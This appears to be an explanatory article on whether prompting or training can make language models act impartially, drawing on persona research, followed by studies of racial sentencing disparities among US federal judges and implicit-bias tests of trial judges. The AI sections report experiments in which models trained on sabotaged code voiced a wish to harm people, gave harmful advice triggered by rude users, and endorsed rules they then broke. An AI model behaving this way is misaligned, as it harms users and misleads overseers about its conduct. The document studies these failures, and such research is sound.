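# Can a language model that simulates biased personas be conditioned to act impartially?

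## The claim, and what it takes to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text written by both prejudiced and fair people, so the same model can produce a racist's forum post and a careful judge's opinion. Employers, teachers and courts have begun to try such models on work in which fairness matters. A common precaution is to tell the model that it is an impartial judge, or that it must disregard an applicant's sex. Any wording of this kind is an impartiality instruction. Experiments can measure whether such an instruction changes the model's decisions, and by how much.

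Instructing a model to be impartial is one form of persona conditioning, which means steering it towards a particular character through its prompt or further training. How well such an instruction can work depends on how a text predictor comes to simulate characters.

### How a text predictor comes to imitate people

Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model practises continuing documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that doing this well requires modelling people. Their example is a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants for himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. Continuing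 a forum argument likewise requires modelling every participant, including their temper and opinions. The model learns personas in this way from real people, fictional characters and imaginary robots, and training it to predict text does not favour the decent ones. If it continued a bigot's post as a tolerant person would, it would be predicting badly, and training would correct it.

A pre-trained model becomes a crude assistant when its input is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and it writes the Assistant's lines. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model itself by reinforcing accurate, helpful replies and discouraging wrong or harmful ones. The persona selection model is the hypothesis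 that the model still writes lines for a character after this stage, and that post-training determines what the character is like. Marks and colleagues, who do alignment research at Anthropic, Claude's developer, credit several earlier writers with the idea.

In its formal version, *The persona selection model* says that pre-training produces a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example counts as evidence, raising the probability of the Assistants that were more likely to give its reply and lowering that of the others. Suppose a model starts with equal probability on a polite and a rude Assistant, and that the polite one would give the reply in a training example 80% of the time and the rude one 20%. One such example raises the probability of the polite Assistant to 80%, a second to 94%, and a third to over 98%.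 The rude Assistant becomes very unlikely, but its probability never reaches zero, so later evidence can raise it again.

Some odd experimental results are consistent with this account. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, it also began to say that it wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a person who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training examples were evidence of a malicious Assistant. When the researchers changed the training prompts to request insecure code openly, the wider malice did not appear, because doing what you are asked reveals little about your character.

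*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also provides evidence from inside the models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the internal activity associated with many character types and found one main direction of variation, which captures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. If so, the Assistant would be one position in a range of characters the model already had, and the others would still be available.

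### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is text that a deployer places before the user's input to set the model's role and rules. According to the persona selection model, it gives the model further evidence about who is speaking, supplied at the time of use. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that this can strongly affect behavior. The researchers trained a model on 8,000 short stories about human characters who advise other people. The adviser was helpful and polite in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. Some stories also gave the adviser an arbitrary quirk. On hearing the words "don't do" something, helpful advisers started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. A second version swapped the animals, in case one quirk was easier to learn. In ordinary chat after training, the Assistant showed the helpful advisers' quirk about 50% of the time and the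 dismissive advisers' quirk about 10% of the time. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive advisers' quirk more often than the helpful advisers' quirk.

So the model had learned both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared, even though it didn't mention bees or crows. A model given a role behaves the way characters of that type behave in its training text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to prompt for a fair judge, provided that the judges in the text behave fairly.

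*R²A* (2026), a paper on fitting personas to tasks, divides the process into two steps: selection, in which the context determines the character, and realization, in which the model acts as that character. In simplified notation, with x for everything in the context, y for a response and z for a possible character:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over all z

The first factor is the weight on each character, and the second is how that character would respond. An impartiality instruction can fall short because it leaves some weight on unfair characters, or because the model decides unfairly even when simulating a fair one.

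The choice of persona can also introduce bias, even when each persona is impartial, because the file being judged is part of x too. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel case of dishonesty, in which a model might conceal its knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching, whenever the subject came up, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Neither character would be lying. A loan system could similarly answer as a lenient clerk when it reads one surname and as a strict clerk when it reads another. The applicants would be treated unequally even though both clerks ignore surnames.

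Deployers cannot freely choose the character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists some defaults that deployers may switch off, including balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example in a debate-practice product. Deployers may also give Claude a different name and personality, but may not instruct it to abandon its core principles while it plays the part. A system prompt for one of these models therefore modifies a character that the developer has already shaped, and a test of "the model by default" tests that character.

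### How far to trust the picture

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On an intermediate view, post-training may build a simple mechanism for switching between characters, as in the Olympics example.

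Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that post-training only shifts weight between existing characters. In one test they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it tends to choose and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time, so the Assistant's preferences had shown up in text it was writing as the user. The pre-trained version gave both results about equal probability. They add that heavier post-training may make future systems less like characters, though they did not notice this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

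*Story Imprinting* raises a different difficulty, because habits carried over to the Assistant from stories that gave no direct evidence about what it is like. The stories were in the third person and only about humans, and a habit such as mentioning bees doesn't indicate any recognisable type of person. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model was matching patterns in its internal state, and that how far a pattern spreads depends on how similar the characters are. Either explanation has much the same practical implication for impartiality: what a model does in a role depends on how similar characters behaved in its training text.

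### The claim at its strongest

The argument for conditioning a model to be fair is that a model that can imitate a bigot can also imitate a fair judge, because its training text contains both, and that a prompt can move it from one to the other. Judges, examiners and referees are a human precedent. They all have private opinions, but on the usual account their role requires them to set those opinions aside, and most of them manage it.

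Impartiality might even be easier for a model than for a person. A human judge has to work against the associations formed by a single upbringing. If the operating-system view is right, the model has no such self beneath the characters it simulates. The bigot and the judge are both simulated characters, so the model doesn't have to restrain the bigot while it simulates the judge.

Real judges are a weaker precedent for impartiality than they seem. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) notes that irrelevant factors often influence court outcomes even though judges try to be impartial, and cites an experiment in which a roll of rigged dice affected the sentences that participants proposed. A model that faithfully imitated real judges would reproduce their lapses as well as their virtues. For the claim to hold, the model has to make decisions as the impartial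 judge described in legal codes and fiction would.

### Three conditions

**The training text must show impartial conduct, not just describe it.** Human writing is full of statements that judges are impartial. Whether such statements are enough to produce impartial behaviour is partly an empirical question, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In an invented world, their models had to assign crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest or by following an egalitarian charter for sharing out the work. The researchers first trained the models on a large volume of documents about the charter, then on worked examples covering five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank in both models when the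 researchers replaced the documents that showed those two clauses in action with the same amount of text that only described them.

Training a model on descriptions of a simple trait can be enough to teach it that trait. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. But impartiality has to hold across an open-ended variety of cases, unlike replying in German, which is a single simple rule.

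A model can also learn an attitude that characters show in their conduct but never state. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, human advisers in the training stories gave correct and willing help with spreadsheets. No character said they disliked the work, but the narration hinted at it through details such as stiff fingers or a pause. After training on these stories, a model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Similarly, a model trained on a text about a judge who says all the right things but is colder toward certain defendants might learn that coldness.

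One response is to write the desired character into the training text from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes today's assistant as a "random mix of inherited pretraining personas" and proposes inserting short first-person reflections by a single, well-defined persona throughout the pre-training documents. In these reflections, the character mostly states its values. The evidence from Baines and colleagues suggests it would be wise to add examples of the character making decisions.

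**The role must govern the model's decisions, not only its stated reasons.** A model can describe fairness fluently and still decide unfairly. In an experiment set in the same invented world, a model was trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When later cases had a cheaper crew than the one the charter favoured, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew against the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model still knew the charter's clauses and endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

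In a related run, Baines and colleagues used a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Their models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, most conditions had a single training run, and the experiment tested thrift rather than prejudice. It still shows that a model's behaviour can differ almost completely from what it endorses, so asking a model whether it is fair, or reading the reasons it gives, is a poor test of what it decides. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people when they describe implicit bias, an association that shows in decisions or in indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test although the person does not state or endorse it.

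**The effect must survive a change of context.** According to the persona selection model, everything in a conversation keeps shifting how much weight a language model gives to different characters. *The Assistant Axis* documents persona drift, in which a model slips away from its usual character and starts to behave harmfully or bizarrely. Emotional conversations are one cause. A model playing a fair role could judge a short, tidy file impartially but become less impartial over a long exchange with an applicant in distress.

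Pressure matters as well as length. The charter model with the 2% of contrary examples abandoned the charter more readily as the disadvantages of following it grew, whereas the model without them did not. A fault may also stay hidden until something triggers it. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which an adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude and in none in which the user stayed polite, so a test with only polite users would have missed the fault.

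### Two senses of impartiality

People call a decision impartial in at least two senses. In the first, the decision maker ignores a feature that should not matter, such as race or sex. In the second, outcomes are equal between groups. The two can conflict. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for driving jobs, and 600 of the men but only 400 of the women hold the required licence. A clerk who ignores sex and approves every licence holder will approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which is impartial only in the first sense. To equalise the outcomes, the clerk would have to consider sex or change the requirement.

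Which sense is right depends on the decision and on one's politics, and no experiment will settle it. Anthropic lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "protection of vulnerable groups" as separate values that Claude must weigh against each other, without ranking them. Most experiments on judges, employers and language models measure the first sense, partly because it is easier to isolate. The researcher changes the feature, keeps the rest of the file the same and sees whether the answer changes. Statistics on sentencing disparities compare the outcomes of real groups, so researchers have to adjust for differences between the cases.

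### Pairs, gaps and what remains

The basic tool is the counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in a feature that should not affect the decision, such as the name on a résumé. The decision gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the two versions' rates of favourable decisions. Residual bias is the decision gap that remains after an attempt to remove it.

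For example, a deployer might test a model on 1,000 loan files, each in two versions, one with a name common in the majority population and one with a name common in a minority. With no special instruction, the model approves 55% of the majority-name versions and 45% of the minority-name versions, a decision gap of 10 percentage points. The deployer then adds a system prompt that casts the model as an impartial loan officer, and the approval rates become 51.5% and 48.5%. The role has suppressed 70% of the original bias, leaving a residual bias of 3 points.

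| | Majority name | Minority name | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 550 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 10 points |
| Impartial role | 515 of 1,000 | 485 of 1,000 | 3 points |

A test should report both figures. "70% suppressed" measures how much the instruction reduced the gap, and "3 points" measures the gap that remains, which is 30 more approvals on the majority side for every 1,000 applicants with each kind of name. The test should also report the direction of the gap, because an instruction can overshoot. If 485 applicants with majority names and 515 of the others were approved, the gap would again be 3 points, but against the majority names. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a 3-point gap from chance depends on the statistical design.

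The size of the gap that remains after a model is prompted to be impartial does not show what causes it. Suppose that by default the model answers 20% of the time as a prejudiced loan officer who favours majority names by 50 points, and otherwise as a fair one who favours neither group. The overall gap is 10 points. If the new prompt cuts the prejudiced officer's share to 6%, the gap falls to 3 points, and a firmer prompt might cut it further. But the gap would also be 3 points if the prompt made the model always answer as an "impartial loan officer", and the model had learned to play that role with a 3-point bias towards majority names. A firmer prompt would then do little, because the model is already in the role.

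## Federal judges and racial disparities in sentencing

Every new US federal judge swears to "administer justice without respect to persons". Judges are appointed for life, so no voter or employer can punish them for an unpopular decision, and the sentencing rules forbid them to consider race, sex, religion or socioeconomic status. If an impartial role is enough to make people decide impartially, these judges should do so. Their decisions are also easy to study in large numbers, because the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judiciary, collects court documents on federal felonies and the more serious misdemeanours. Its *2025 Sourcebook* covers 66,662 cases from a single year.

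### How a judge arrives at a sentence

Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write sentencing guidelines, because judges had been giving very different sentences for similar crimes. Under the guidelines, a judge assigns the crime to one of 43 offence levels and the defendant to one of six categories of criminal history. Trespass starts at level 4 and kidnapping at level 32, and details such as a gun or a large financial loss raise the level. Each combination of level and category gives a narrow sentencing range, such as eight to fourteen months.

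Judges can also sentence outside the range. They reduce some sentences at the prosecutor's request, often as part of a plea bargain or to reward a defendant for helping with another case, and others on their own initiative. Congress has separately set mandatory minimum sentences for certain crimes, many involving drugs or firearms. If prosecutors charge one of these crimes and win a conviction, the judge can go below the minimum only in limited circumstances.

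### The Commission's figures

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in federal court between October 2016 and September 2021. As of September 2026, it was the newest study of its kind on the Commission's list of publications. The Commission used multiple regression to estimate how much sentencing outcomes differed between groups after adjusting for other recorded differences. It adjusted for the bottom of the guideline range, whether the judge had gone outside that range, the type of offence, weapons, violence, and any mandatory minimum. It also adjusted for the defendant's age, education, citizenship and criminal history, and for whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or was already in custody.

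After these adjustments, Black men's sentences were 13.4% longer than White men's, and Hispanic men's were 11.2% longer. If a White man got 50 months, a Black man with the same recorded characteristics would get nearly 57. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's.

The Commission then analyzed the choice between prison and probation separately from the length of prison sentences. Among people for whom the law allowed either prison or probation, Black men's odds of getting probation were 23.4% lower than White men's, and Hispanic men's were 26.6% lower. If a White man had a 20% chance of probation, a comparable Black man would have a chance of about 16%. Among people sent to prison, the gaps in sentence length were much smaller, at 4.7% for Black men and 1.9% for Hispanic men. The Commission concluded that most of the overall difference arises in the decision whether to imprison someone,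 even though only about 6% of sentences were probation.

The racial disparity depends on the crime. In firearms cases, Black men had 40.4% lower odds of probation than White men, but their prison terms were only 2% longer. In fraud cases, the two groups had similar odds of probation, but Black men's prison terms were 9.2% longer.

Splitting the decision in two can also hide part of the difference. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, warned about this method years before the Commission adopted it. Suppose judges send Black men to prison for minor thefts for which White men get probation. The Black men in prison will then have committed milder crimes on average than the White men in prison, possibly in ways that the records do not show. If both groups get equally long prison terms, the judges have treated the Black men more harshly at both steps, but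 a comparison of prison terms will show no gap. Starr prefers to analyse all sentences together and count probation as zero months.

A similar problem affects another of the Commission's findings, that the gap in prison terms is concentrated in short sentences. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer than White men's among people who received 18 months or less, 1.3% longer between 18 months and five years, and about 1% shorter above that. But the Commission grouped people by the sentence they received. If a White man got 17 months and an otherwise identical Black man got 20, they would fall into different groups, and neither group's comparison would include the three-month difference.

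### What the regression leaves out

Real courts don't produce counterfactual pairs, though researchers can invent them, as in experiments on judges' implicit bias. A regression compares different men who look alike in the records, but a judge sees more than the records contain. For example, the judge reads a report on each defendant that may describe his work history and family, details the Commission does not routinely extract. If judges give shorter sentences to defendants who have a steady job, and Black defendants are less likely to have one, a racial gap would appear even if every judge ignored race.

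*Demographic Differences in Sentencing* (Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell, 2017), the Commission's previous report, warned that its results "should not be taken to suggest discrimination on the part of judges". The 2023 report likewise identifies no cause for the differences and recommends using its results with caution.

Violence in a defendant's criminal history, one possible explanation other than bias, accounts for very little of the sentencing gap between Black and White men. It had seemed a plausible explanation for part of the gap because, in a sample of cases from 2000, 43.7% of Black defendants had violence in their criminal history, compared with 24.4% of White defendants. For years the Commission had no routine data on past violence, but when Schmitt and colleagues added it for 2016, the gap only fell from 20.7% to 20.4%. The criminal-history score had apparently already captured most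 of what mattered to judges. There is no similar test yet for employment or family ties.

### Charges and plea bargains

Missing information might make judges look more biased than they are, but some critics think the Commission's bigger mistake is adjusting for too much. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, point out that the guideline range partly depends on prosecutors' decisions about charges and plea offers.

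Suppose two men commit the same robbery, but prosecutors charge the Black man more severely, so his sentencing range starts at 60 months and the White man's at 45. If the judge sentences each man to the bottom of his range, a regression that adjusts for the range will show no gap, although the Black man's sentence is 15 months longer. If prosecutors had instead charged the White man more severely and the judge had corrected for it by giving both men 45 months, the regression would show a bias against the Black man. The Commission's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened before sentencing.

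The Commission also adjusts for whether the judge went outside the guideline range, which is part of the decision under study. Schmitt and colleagues report that Black men were 21.2% less likely than White men to receive a reduction that the prosecutor had not requested. Adjusting for the reduction removes that difference from the estimate of the overall gap. In *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012) object that such measures are "not control variables, but outcome variables", but the 2023 model still includes them.

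In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Starr and Rehavi (2014) tried to avoid these problems by starting at arrest. They linked the records of four federal agencies to follow men through to sentencing, and compared Black and White men who had been arrested for the same offence and had similar criminal histories. In cases from 2007 to 2009, Black men's sentences were about 10% longer. The prosecutor's early decision whether to file a charge with a mandatory minimum could explain between half and all of this gap. Starr and Rehavi estimated that Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing such a charge that comparable White men had.

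On those estimates, judges and everyone else who acts after charging could account for at most half of a 10% gap. However, Starr and Rehavi had to leave drug cases out of their analysis of initial charges, because the drug statutes are so broad that the charge alone does not indicate how serious the case is. An arrest record is also only a rough guide to what someone did, and because the comparison starts at arrest, it misses any bias in whom the police arrest. The figures also do not prove that prosecutors discriminate, since prosecutors too may know things about a case that are not in the data.

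The Federal Defenders, the public lawyers who represent defendants in these courts, also blame prosecutors more than judges. They have an interest in this argument because they oppose a return to mandatory guidelines. In a 2018 fact sheet criticising the Commission's 2017 report, they highlight a figure that the Commission left out of its key findings. Black men's sentences were 16.8% longer than White men's among those who received reductions on the judge's own initiative, and 28.7% longer among those whose reductions the prosecutor had sponsored for reasons other than help with another case.

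This comparison is weaker than it looks because judges often still had discretion in the prosecutor-sponsored cases. By the Federal Defenders' own figures for 2016, 72.2% of these reductions followed a plea agreement, and about half of those agreements bound the judge. So in more than 60% of the cases, no plea agreement bound the judge, although the prosecutor's recommendation may have strongly influenced the decision.

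### Judges in the same courthouse

Differences between districts are no easier to interpret. In *Federal criminal sentencing*, Topaz, Ning and colleagues (2023) found unexplained sentencing differences between White and minority defendants in 14 of the 94 federal districts. Judges might be responsible, but so might local prosecutors or defence lawyers.

Comparing judges in the same courthouse avoids much of this problem, because federal courthouses generally assign criminal cases to judges at random. TRAC is a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records. Its *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* explains that, with enough cases, every judge in a courthouse should get roughly the same mix of crimes and defendants, including characteristics that nobody records. The same prosecutors will also have brought the charges.

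Suppose Judge A's sentences average 4 months longer for Black defendants than for White defendants, and Judge B's average 12 months longer. If both judges hear many cases randomly assigned from the same pool, the 8-month difference between their gaps must come from how they sentence rather than from their cases. The comparison does not explain the 4 months common to both gaps, which could come from the cases or from a bias the judges share.

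It also doesn't prove that Judge B is reacting to race itself. B might sentence gun crimes unusually harshly in a courthouse where Black defendants are more likely to face gun charges. B would then be impartial in the sense of ignoring race, but would still produce unequal outcomes.

Chance is another complication, because even judges who ignore race will have somewhat different racial gaps in their sentencing. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) used felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, to simulate how much these gaps would vary by chance if race had no influence on the judges. The gap between Black and White defendants' imprisonment rates varied significantly more among the real judges than in the simulation. The study covers a state court, not a federal one, but its method is among the most convincing available because it does not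 require a record of every relevant fact about a case.

Racial disparities in sentencing seem to vary widely among federal judges. Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*, analysed 380,000 sentences from 2006 to 2019, adjusting for the district and the characteristics of the case. The average gap between Black and White defendants was 13%. For a judge one standard deviation above the average, it was 39%. For Hispanic defendants, the figures were 19% and 49%.

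If judges' racial gaps in sentencing follow a bell curve, about one judge in six has a gap at least one standard deviation above the average. A judge one standard deviation below it would give Black defendants somewhat shorter sentences than White ones. The average therefore describes few judges well, and a defendant's prospects depend heavily on which judge he gets. Comparing judges within a district is slightly less reliable than comparing them within one courthouse, since a district may have several courthouses with different caseloads. But unrecorded differences between cases would have to vary greatly from judge to judge to produce so wide a spread.

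### Do binding rules help?

If the role leaves judges this much room to differ, stricter rules might narrow the gap. Researchers could test this after the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in January 2005. Until then, the federal sentencing guidelines had been mandatory, and judges could depart from them only for specified reasons. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a judge could increase the maximum sentence based on facts no jury had found. It made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the recommended range, but they need not follow it. In December 2007, two more decisions, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the range.

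If binding rules had been limiting disparity, it should have grown once they were relaxed. Schmitt and colleagues found that it did, using the Commission's method.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | How much longer Black men's sentences were than White men's |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 to April 2003 | Mandatory | 11.2% |
| May 2003 to June 2004 | Mandatory, after Congress restricted reductions | 5.5% |
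| January 2005 to December 2007 | Advisory after *Booker* | 15.2% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | Advisory, with weaker review on appeal | 19.5% |
| October 2011 to September 2016 | Advisory, with weaker review on appeal | 19.1% |

The gap was smallest when the rules were tightest, and it more than tripled afterwards. The 2023 report put it at 13.4%, down from 19.1%, but the Commission had changed its model by then, so the gap may not have actually fallen.

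The gap also changed considerably while the guidelines were still mandatory. The Federal Defenders cite an earlier Commission analysis in which it was 14.2% in 1999, 8.2% in 2001 and undetectable in 2002. *Booker* cannot have caused those changes, so other factors must be able to shift the gap by a similar amount. Like the Commission's other estimates, these figures are weakened by adjusting for charges and reductions, which *Booker* may have affected.

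Starr and Rehavi reached a different answer by measuring disparity from arrest onward and looking for a sudden change after *Booker*. A slow rise over several years could have other causes, such as changes in the mix of crimes or in which judges are serving, but a jump in the weeks after the decision would be harder to attribute to them. They found no jump, and the gap may have narrowed slightly. Their estimate also did not grow from 2003 to 2009, while the Commission's roughly quadrupled.

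They are cautious about this result. *Booker* applied to every federal court at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Lower courts had also already been confused for months, because an earlier ruling on Washington State's guidelines had cast doubt on the federal ones. And a test for sudden change cannot detect an effect that builds over years.

Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, looked at a longer period, from 1994 to 2010, and found that the gap did grow after *Booker*. Black defendants' sentences lengthened by two months relative to those of similar White defendants in the same district. This increase was 4% of the average sentence and doubled the earlier gap. Judges became more likely to go above the guideline range for Black defendants than for similar White ones, and less likely to go below it. The result held when Yang adjusted for the offence at arrest, which addresses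 part of Starr and Rehavi's criticism of earlier work.

Yang also matched almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. Because courts assign cases at random, differences between groups of judges in the same court should come from the judges themselves. Disparity increased more among judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, and neither their inexperience nor the president who appointed them explained the difference. Yang suggests that judges who had spent years under mandatory guidelines had internalized them, and so followed them more closely than newer judges did once the guidelines became advisory.

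This could reconcile the two studies. If experienced judges carried on much as before, disparity would grow as new judges arrived rather than jump in early 2005. Starr and Rehavi reasonably reply that judges began departing from the guidelines far more often almost immediately. If they were inclined to use their new freedom in ways that hurt Black defendants, some of the effect should have appeared at once. The timing of the growth in disparity therefore matters a great deal, and Yang found the clearest increase after the later decisions that weakened appellate review.

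Prosecutors adapted as well. Yang found that after *Booker*, Black defendants became more likely than White ones to face mandatory minimums that constrained the judge. Legal scholars have long argued that restricting discretion in one part of the criminal justice system shifts it to another. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparity, and that mandatory minimums do more to create it.

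A binding rule can also produce unequal outcomes even when judges apply it the same way to everyone. For many years the law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people convicted of crack offences were Black. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject that ratio. Penalties for crack later fell, and the unadjusted difference between Black and White men's average sentences shrank from 34 months in 2006 to nine months in 2016. The Federal Defenders treat this as evidence that disparity has declined. Schmitt and colleagues disagree, because the fall came largely from the change in crack penalties, and the gap between men with similar cases stayed about the same. The Defenders are judging impartiality by the outcomes of whole groups, while Schmitt and colleagues are judging it by the treatment of similar individuals.

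The same disagreement affects proposals for reform. In *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, Weiss (2026) argues for letting judges reconsider individual sentences because this can undo disparities created by prosecutors and legislatures, even though judges vary. The proposal works only if judges correct more unfairness than they add, and the evidence from *Booker* does not settle whether they would.

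Researchers still dispute how much judges contribute to the average sentencing gap between Black and White defendants. Even if charging decisions explain the whole gap, individual judges could still lean in opposite directions, with their effects cancelling out in the average. The variation between judges suggests that some do treat Black and White defendants differently despite their oath and lifetime appointment, so holding an impartial role does not guarantee equal treatment.

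## Trial judges tested for implicit bias

In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009) tested 133 trial judges for implicit bias and gave them invented cases, because real courts do not produce pairs of cases that differ in only one detail. They concluded that judges carry the same racial associations as other people, that these can affect their decisions, and that judges can compensate when they see the need. If they are right, people in an impartial role can act impartially, provided they notice when to be careful.

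### How the Implicit Association Test works

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task. A computer shows faces and words one at a time, and the person presses a left or right key to sort each one into a category. The race version uses Black and White faces, pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "agony". The judges completed seven rounds.

| Round | Left key | Right key |
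|---|---|---|
| 1 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | White faces or good words | Black faces or bad words |
| 5 | Bad words | Good words |
| 6 and 7 | White faces or bad words | Black faces or good words |

The score comes from rounds four and seven, which have forty items each. The other rounds are practice. Someone who associates White people with good things should find round four easy, because that person already associates the categories that share a key. In round seven, the categories that share a key clash, and the person slows down, much as green ink makes the word "blue" harder to read.

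Suppose a judge averages 900 milliseconds per item in round four and 1,100 in round seven. The raw score is the difference, 200 milliseconds, in the direction psychologists call a white preference. Slow typists tend to get larger raw scores, so Rachlinski and colleagues divided each judge's raw score by the standard deviation of that judge's response times when comparing scores with decisions. If that standard deviation was 500 milliseconds, this judge would score 0.4.

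### The judges and their scores

Rachlinski and colleagues recruited the judges at three judicial education conferences. Seventy worked in a large eastern city, 45 in a large western city, and 18 in various towns in one state. The judges did not know the subject beforehand, and the eastern group included about three-quarters of the judges in its jurisdiction and the western group about half, so the sample was not limited to judges interested in bias. It had 85 White, 33 Black, 11 Latino and 4 Asian judges. The researchers grouped the Latino judges with the Black judges and the Asian judges with the White judges for analysis, and "Black judges" and "White judges" below refer to these combined groups.

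The White judges averaged 216 milliseconds faster in round four than in round seven, and 87% of them showed a white preference. The Black judges varied much more. About 44% showed a white preference, and their average difference was only 26 milliseconds. In large samples of internet users, the average difference was 158 milliseconds for White people and 39 for Black people. The White judges' higher figure may not mean that they were more biased than the public, because they responded slowly and all did the rounds in the same order, and both factors can inflate the score.

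Being a judge had not removed the associations. Rachlinski and colleagues contrast the judges with "chronic egalitarians", people who have long been personally committed to ridding themselves of prejudice, some of whom show no white preference on the test. A professional commitment to equality did not have the same effect. Working alongside Black colleagues did not do much either, since White judges in the eastern city, where about half the bench was Black, still showed a clear white preference.

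### Cases that only hinted at race

An association affects a defendant only if it changes a decision, so the judges also decided two cases about boys whose race the text did not mention. William, aged 13, had shoplifted $90 worth of goods from a toy shop. Michael, almost 17, had used a gun to rob a petrol station of $267. For each boy, the judges chose one of seven outcomes, from an oral warning to transfer to an adult court, and estimated how likely he was to reoffend.

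Beforehand, the judges had done what looked like a test of spatial attention. Words flashed in a corner of the screen for 153 milliseconds before a string of letters covered them, too briefly for most people to read them consciously. Half the judges saw words that Americans associate with Black people, such as "Harlem" and "reggae", and the other half saw words with no common theme. Psychologists call this technique subliminal priming. A programming error cut the flashes to 64 milliseconds for the eastern judges, who made up more than half the sample.

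The priming made no overall difference. On the seven-point scale, William's outcome averaged 2.34 after the race-related words and 2.40 after the neutral ones, while Michael's averaged 4.92 and 4.97, respectively. In an earlier experiment by Sandra Graham and Brian Lowery, police and parole officers judged young offenders more harshly after seeing the same race-related words.

The judges' IAT scores seemed to affect how they responded to the priming. Those with a white preference chose harsher outcomes after the race-related words than after the neutral ones, while those with a black preference chose milder outcomes. But the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, a p-value below .05. The p-values were .07 for William and .06 for Michael, meaning that chance alone would produce patterns at least this strong about 7% and 6% of the time. Because the same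 judges decided both cases, the two results do not independently confirm each other. The scores also did not significantly predict any of the estimates of reoffending.

### A case that stated the defendant's race

In the third case, a high-school basketball player called Andre Barkley had pushed a teammate into some lockers and made a weak claim of self-defense. Some judges read that Barkley was African American and his victim Caucasian, and the others read the reverse. Samuel Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth had written the case for an earlier experiment with White members of the public, so the judges can be compared with that group. The decision gap here is the difference in acquittal rates.

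| | Convicted the Black defendant | Convicted the White defendant | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White judges | 33 of 45 (73.3%) | 35 of 44 (79.5%) | 6 points in the Black defendant's favour |
| Black judges | 9 of 18 (50%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 42 points in the Black defendant's favour |
| White members of the public | 90% | 70% | 20 points in the White defendant's favour |

The White judges' gap was not statistically significant, and their IAT scores did not predict their verdicts. If anything, the judges with a stronger white preference were slightly harder on the White defendant.

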